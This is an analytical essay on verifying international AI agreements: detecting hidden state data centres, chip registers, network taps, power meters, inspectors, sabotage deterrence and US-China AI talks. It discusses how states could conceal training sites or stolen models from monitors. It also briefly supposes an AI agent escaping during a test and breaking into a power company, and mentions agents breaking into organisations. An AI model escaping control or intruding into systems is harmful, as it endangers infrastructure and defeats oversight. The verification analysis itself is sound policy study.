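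From 1 January 2027, California must publish an annual count of critical safety incidents, without naming companies. New York's first report follows in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. If California counts none for 2026, a year in which AI agents broke into several organisations, either its definition is too narrow or companies are not reporting. A higher count would be more encouraging if officials can also show that the reports led them to secure a system, warn a victim or question a company.

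## Whether states could detect each other's secret AI programmes

The disclosure laws apply to companies. A government that trains a model for its own army or spies has good reasons not to tell a rival. If the rival learned what the model could do, it could repair the weaknesses the model was meant to exploit, copy the approach or try to sabotage the project. A government may also hide a programme to conceal how far behind it is.

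This is a problem even for a state with no secret programme, because it can't easily prove that it has none. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is secretly building a model that would give the rival a decisive military advantage. Being caught unprepared would do the government 100 units of harm. Racing to build its own model would prevent that but cause 20 units of harm, through money spent and safety tests skipped. The expected harm from holding back is 30 units (0.3 × 100), so the government races, although the rival probably has no programme. The rival notices and now has a reason to start one. The United States began its atomic bomb project partly because it feared a German bomb, which Germany turned out to be nowhere near building.

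Suppose inspectors would find a real programme 80% of the time, and they find nothing. The chance that one exists falls to about 8% (0.3 × 0.2 ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7)), so holding back has an expected loss of only 8 and the government can wait. With these numbers, inspections would change the decision even if they found only a little over 40% of real programmes. Imperfect verification can therefore help a lot, unless a government thinks the loss would be so great that even a 1% chance of it is too much.

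This fear already affects domestic law. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, notes that lobbyists in Washington argued that strict safety rules would give away America's lead to China, while the Chinese government retreated from its own stricter proposals.

### What the public knows about classified work

American officials have announced a good deal of secret work that uses AI. Anthropic released models for agencies that handle classified information in June 2025, and a month later the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The classified hacking tests under Executive Order 14409 are another example.

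Less is public about China. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used one of Meta's open models to build a tool for military intelligence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

These examples mostly concern governments using models that companies built. They don't show whether either government has secretly trained a frontier model of its own. Outsiders would probably hear nothing even if one had, so the lack of reports is very weak evidence that neither has.

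A government could also reserve part of a company's ordinary data centre for a secret programme and classify only the work. A rival that wants to rule out secret work therefore has to both look for undeclared chips and find out what the declared ones are doing.

### How large a hidden site would be

xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis used about 300 megawatts (MW) for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, a hidden site with 100,000 chips would draw about 150 MW, and one with 10,000 would draw about 15 MW. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, also estimate about 150 MW for 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives 130 MW.

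The table adds the time each site would need for 10^26 calculations, the threshold the American state laws use to define a frontier model. The times are based on each chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, roughly what an H100 does in a large training run.

| Chips | Power | Time for 10^26 calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | About a month |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | About 10 months |
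| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | About 8 years |
| 8 | 12 kilowatts | About 1,000 years |

A state needs many thousands of chips for months to train a frontier model in secret. But if it has stolen a finished model, it may be able to run a copy on eight recent chips, which together draw about 12 kW, little more than a powerful electric shower. A thousand copies would need 12 MW in total. Because the copies don't have to exchange data with one another, the state could put ten in each of a hundred office buildings, where they would draw no more than about 120 kW per building.

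Splitting up a training run is harder because the chips constantly have to combine their results. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each could pass for ordinary data centres, since about 500 data centres worldwide could already draw more than 10 MW, according to a 2023 estimate. But the sites would need very fast connections, which are expensive and which a rival could also look for.

Hidden sites are also getting smaller. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a site could do the same work after three years with about 37 MW instead of 150 MW.

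### Satellite images and electricity data

A satellite can photograph a new substation, rows of cooling equipment or trucks delivering generators, and an infrared camera can detect waste heat. xAI's Colossus data centre shows how this might work. It is in a former appliance factory, which disguises it fairly well, but in 2025 an environmental group flew over with an infrared camera and found 33 gas turbines giving off heat, far more than the city's mayor had said were running.

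But the group already knew where to look and could fly over Memphis. Spies searching another country for a 150 MW site would find many factories that use as much power, and an aluminium smelter can use several times more. They would have to look for a mismatch, such as a smelter that never receives ore. A government could also keep the site off the public grid. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, which would be enough.

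Teague and colleagues examined an extreme case, in which a state puts 100,000 chips on the seabed. Microsoft ran 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. Satellites would probably miss the heat, because a current of 0.17 metres a second through an area 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep could absorb 200 MW while warming by only 0.3 °C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres, usually inside the state's territorial waters, and the hum they picked up would have the same frequency as that of wind farms and ships' generators.

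Building the site would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the necessary power cables. Satellites can track these ships. Technicians would also need regular access to the chips for repairs. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

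Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would do better to use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Such a site may be easier to detect once it is running, but its construction attracts much less attention. Satellites cannot show whether the chips in any of these places are training a weapon or forecasting the weather.

### Records of chip sales

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so governments could require them to register each chip's serial number, owner and location. Inspectors would then visit randomly chosen sites and check that the registered chips are there. This could reveal a site hidden from cameras, because its chips would be missing from their registered locations.

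The count of chips has to be very accurate. If a country has bought 5 million chips and inspectors can account for 98% of them, the missing 2% is 100,000 chips, enough for a large site. Some of the missing chips will have broken or been scrapped, and a government can claim that this explains all of them.

A register would also miss smuggled chips, chips sold before it began and chips a country makes without reporting them. The last gap is growing in China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of the best Nvidia chips they could legally buy because China was building up its own chip industry (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). President Trump said he would accept selling China no chips (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).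 Ending sales would slow Chinese developers, but it would also make American sales records useless for counting China's new chips.

### Monitoring what the chips do

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they still have to find out what people use it for. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe three technical ways to do this.

**Features built into the chips** could keep a protected record of the programs each chip runs, and inspectors could check that record without seeing the company's secrets. In principle this gives the most complete view. But China and the United States would each have to trust that the other's chips report only what the treaty allows. Many existing chips aren't secure enough and might need replacing.

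**Network taps** are devices that copy the data passing between chips. Both sides could inspect and approve a tap, then check whether the copied data matches the work the developer has declared. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres. Nobody has yet shown how to confirm from this traffic that the chips did only the declared work.

**Power meters and repeated calculations.** A developer declares what it trained and saves snapshots during training. Inspectors pick random sections of the training, each running from one snapshot to the next, repeat the calculations on computers both sides trust, and check whether the results match. If the developer falsified 5% of the sections, checking 60 would catch it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). Inspectors also use power meters to check whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity the chips used. A developer might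 still design data or code to pass inspection dishonestly, and researchers are working on tests for that.

Meters also have a margin of error. If they are accurate to 3% at a site with 100,000 chips, the owner could secretly use about 3,000 of them, enough to run 375 copies of a stolen model at eight chips each. Baker and colleagues limit most of their claims to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, though they think built-in features and network taps might also reveal smaller uses.

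Taps and meters work only at sites where someone has installed them, so states would need another way to find hidden chips.

### Inspectors, spies and employees

Inspectors inside a building can count the chips, look for tampering and ask what a locked room is for. They need permission to enter, and a government may reasonably fear that they will steal model weights or training methods. If it refuses, other states can treat the refusal as a violation, as they do in nuclear agreements. Inspectors also need a reason to choose one factory out of thousands, which usually has to come from satellite images, chip records or a person.

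Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without a treaty or the rival's consent. A spy in the ministry that pays for an underground data centre may reveal the centre's location and purpose. Agencies can also intercept messages or break into a project's computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, including spies, leaks and whistleblowers, as usable within a year, while much of the monitoring hardware still needs development.

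An intelligence agency often can't show its evidence to anyone else without exposing its source. Other governments then have to take its word, which can be badly wrong, as American intelligence about Iraqi weapons was in 2003.

Employees could also reveal secret programmes. An agreement could give them a confidential way to report hidden work to an international body, which could interview staff and compare their answers. Neither method needs new technology. Both are more likely to expose a large training project, which needs many engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might talk, than the use of a stolen model, which a dozen loyal officers could run. Whistleblowers in an authoritarian country might need protection abroad for themselves and their relatives.

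Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of evidence: built-in chip features, network taps, power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If three methods each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, and their failures were independent, a state would escape all three only 12.5% of the time. But the methods can fail together, because a state that hides an entire site from its own AI companies avoids all the taps and meters and most potential whistleblowers at once. Baker and colleagues also consider the technical methods easy to get around until engineers have built and tested much more of the equipment.

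### The threat of sabotage

Governments could also try to deter a secret programme instead of negotiating limits. Besides the non-proliferation policy described earlier, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from using AI to dominate the world. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state seemed close to a decisive lead, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that ruin a training run, and could eventually bomb the data centre. Expecting this, no state would try for dominance.

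The proposal has an advantage over a treaty because it doesn't require anyone's signature. Its supporters can also argue that a bid for superintelligence would need an enormous data centre, and that AI companies are poorly protected against spies.

But to threaten sabotage, a rival has to know that the project exists, where its computers are and roughly how close it is to success. Teague and colleagues observe that deterrence, like a treaty, depends on being able to locate a rival's computing power. A secret programme hides this information, and the threat of sabotage gives states another reason to build underground. A nuclear state can deter an attack without knowing the enemy's plans, because it can retaliate after the first missile lands. With AI, a rival has to sabotage the project before it succeeds, so discovering it late may be useless.

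False alarms could be just as dangerous. Suppose one of 50 suspicious sites is a secret project, and an intelligence agency has a 90% chance of flagging a secret project and a 5% chance of flagging an innocent site. On average it will flag 0.9 secret projects and 2.45 innocent sites, so about 27% of flagged sites will be secret projects. A government that bombed a site on this evidence alone would usually hit the wrong target and might start a war.

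Sabotage also works better against training than against a finished model. If the developer has already copied the weights to a second site, destroying the first site achieves little. Sabotage is most plausible as part of the strategy when the target is a huge training run that everyone can see, which is also the case where a treaty would be easiest to verify.

### What the United States and China have agreed

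In May 2026 Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that on 30 August a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said substantive talks would require proof that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

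After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which share these phrases and are nearly the same. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and promised the next exchange "by November". China's State Council called it AI and wrote "in November".

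Neither quoted passage mentions inspections, chip counts or a duty to declare models. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

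In a speech on 10 November, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Such an exchange could help with verification later, since two states can't check compliance with a rule about dangerous models until they agree on how to test for danger.

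The leaders met on 19 November. In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) took from Xinhua, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, which would leave out smaller operations. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day, also without details.

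Even a clear written promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would be hard to check. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour on a model's advice is involved in every decision, but satellite images can't show whether he read the evidence.

The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American AI agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the break-in wasn't a deliberate attack. But each government chooses what to report through the channel. If the agent ran on a secret military model, reporting the incident would reveal the model, so the government would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

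Regular talks may also give each state some indirect information about the other's AI work. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued that they help the US government see where China is going with AI (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials presumably hope to learn as much about the United States. But neither side can rely on the talks to rule out a secret programme.

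### A trial of verification

Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and teams that try to defeat the proposed methods. Two allies, such as the United States and Britain, could start without waiting for China. A team in each country would hide equipment, and a team from the other would look for it using only methods a treaty might allow.

The hiding team could use real AI chips at some sites and, to save money, ordinary electrical equipment that draws as much power and gives off as much heat at others. It would need sites of about 15 MW and 150 MW, some underground and some in working factories, as well as small groups of servers running a stand-in for a stolen model. The searchers would also have to examine similar factories that contain no hidden site, because a method that flags every factory is useless. The searchers should not know how many hidden sites there are.

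A separate trial could test monitoring at a known data centre. In randomly chosen weeks, staff would secretly train or run a forbidden model, and inspectors would try to identify those weeks from the taps, meters and repeated calculations. The staff should know exactly how the monitoring works, since a hostile government would try to find out.

The test would need many hidden sites to measure the detection rate precisely. If the searchers found all of 20 hidden sites, they could be 95% confident only that their detection rate for similar sites was at least 86% (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). By the earlier calculation, even a much lower rate could be enough to discourage a race. If the searchers usually found the 150 MW sites but almost never the small groups of servers, a treaty could limit large training runs but could not credibly promise to stop states from running stolen models.
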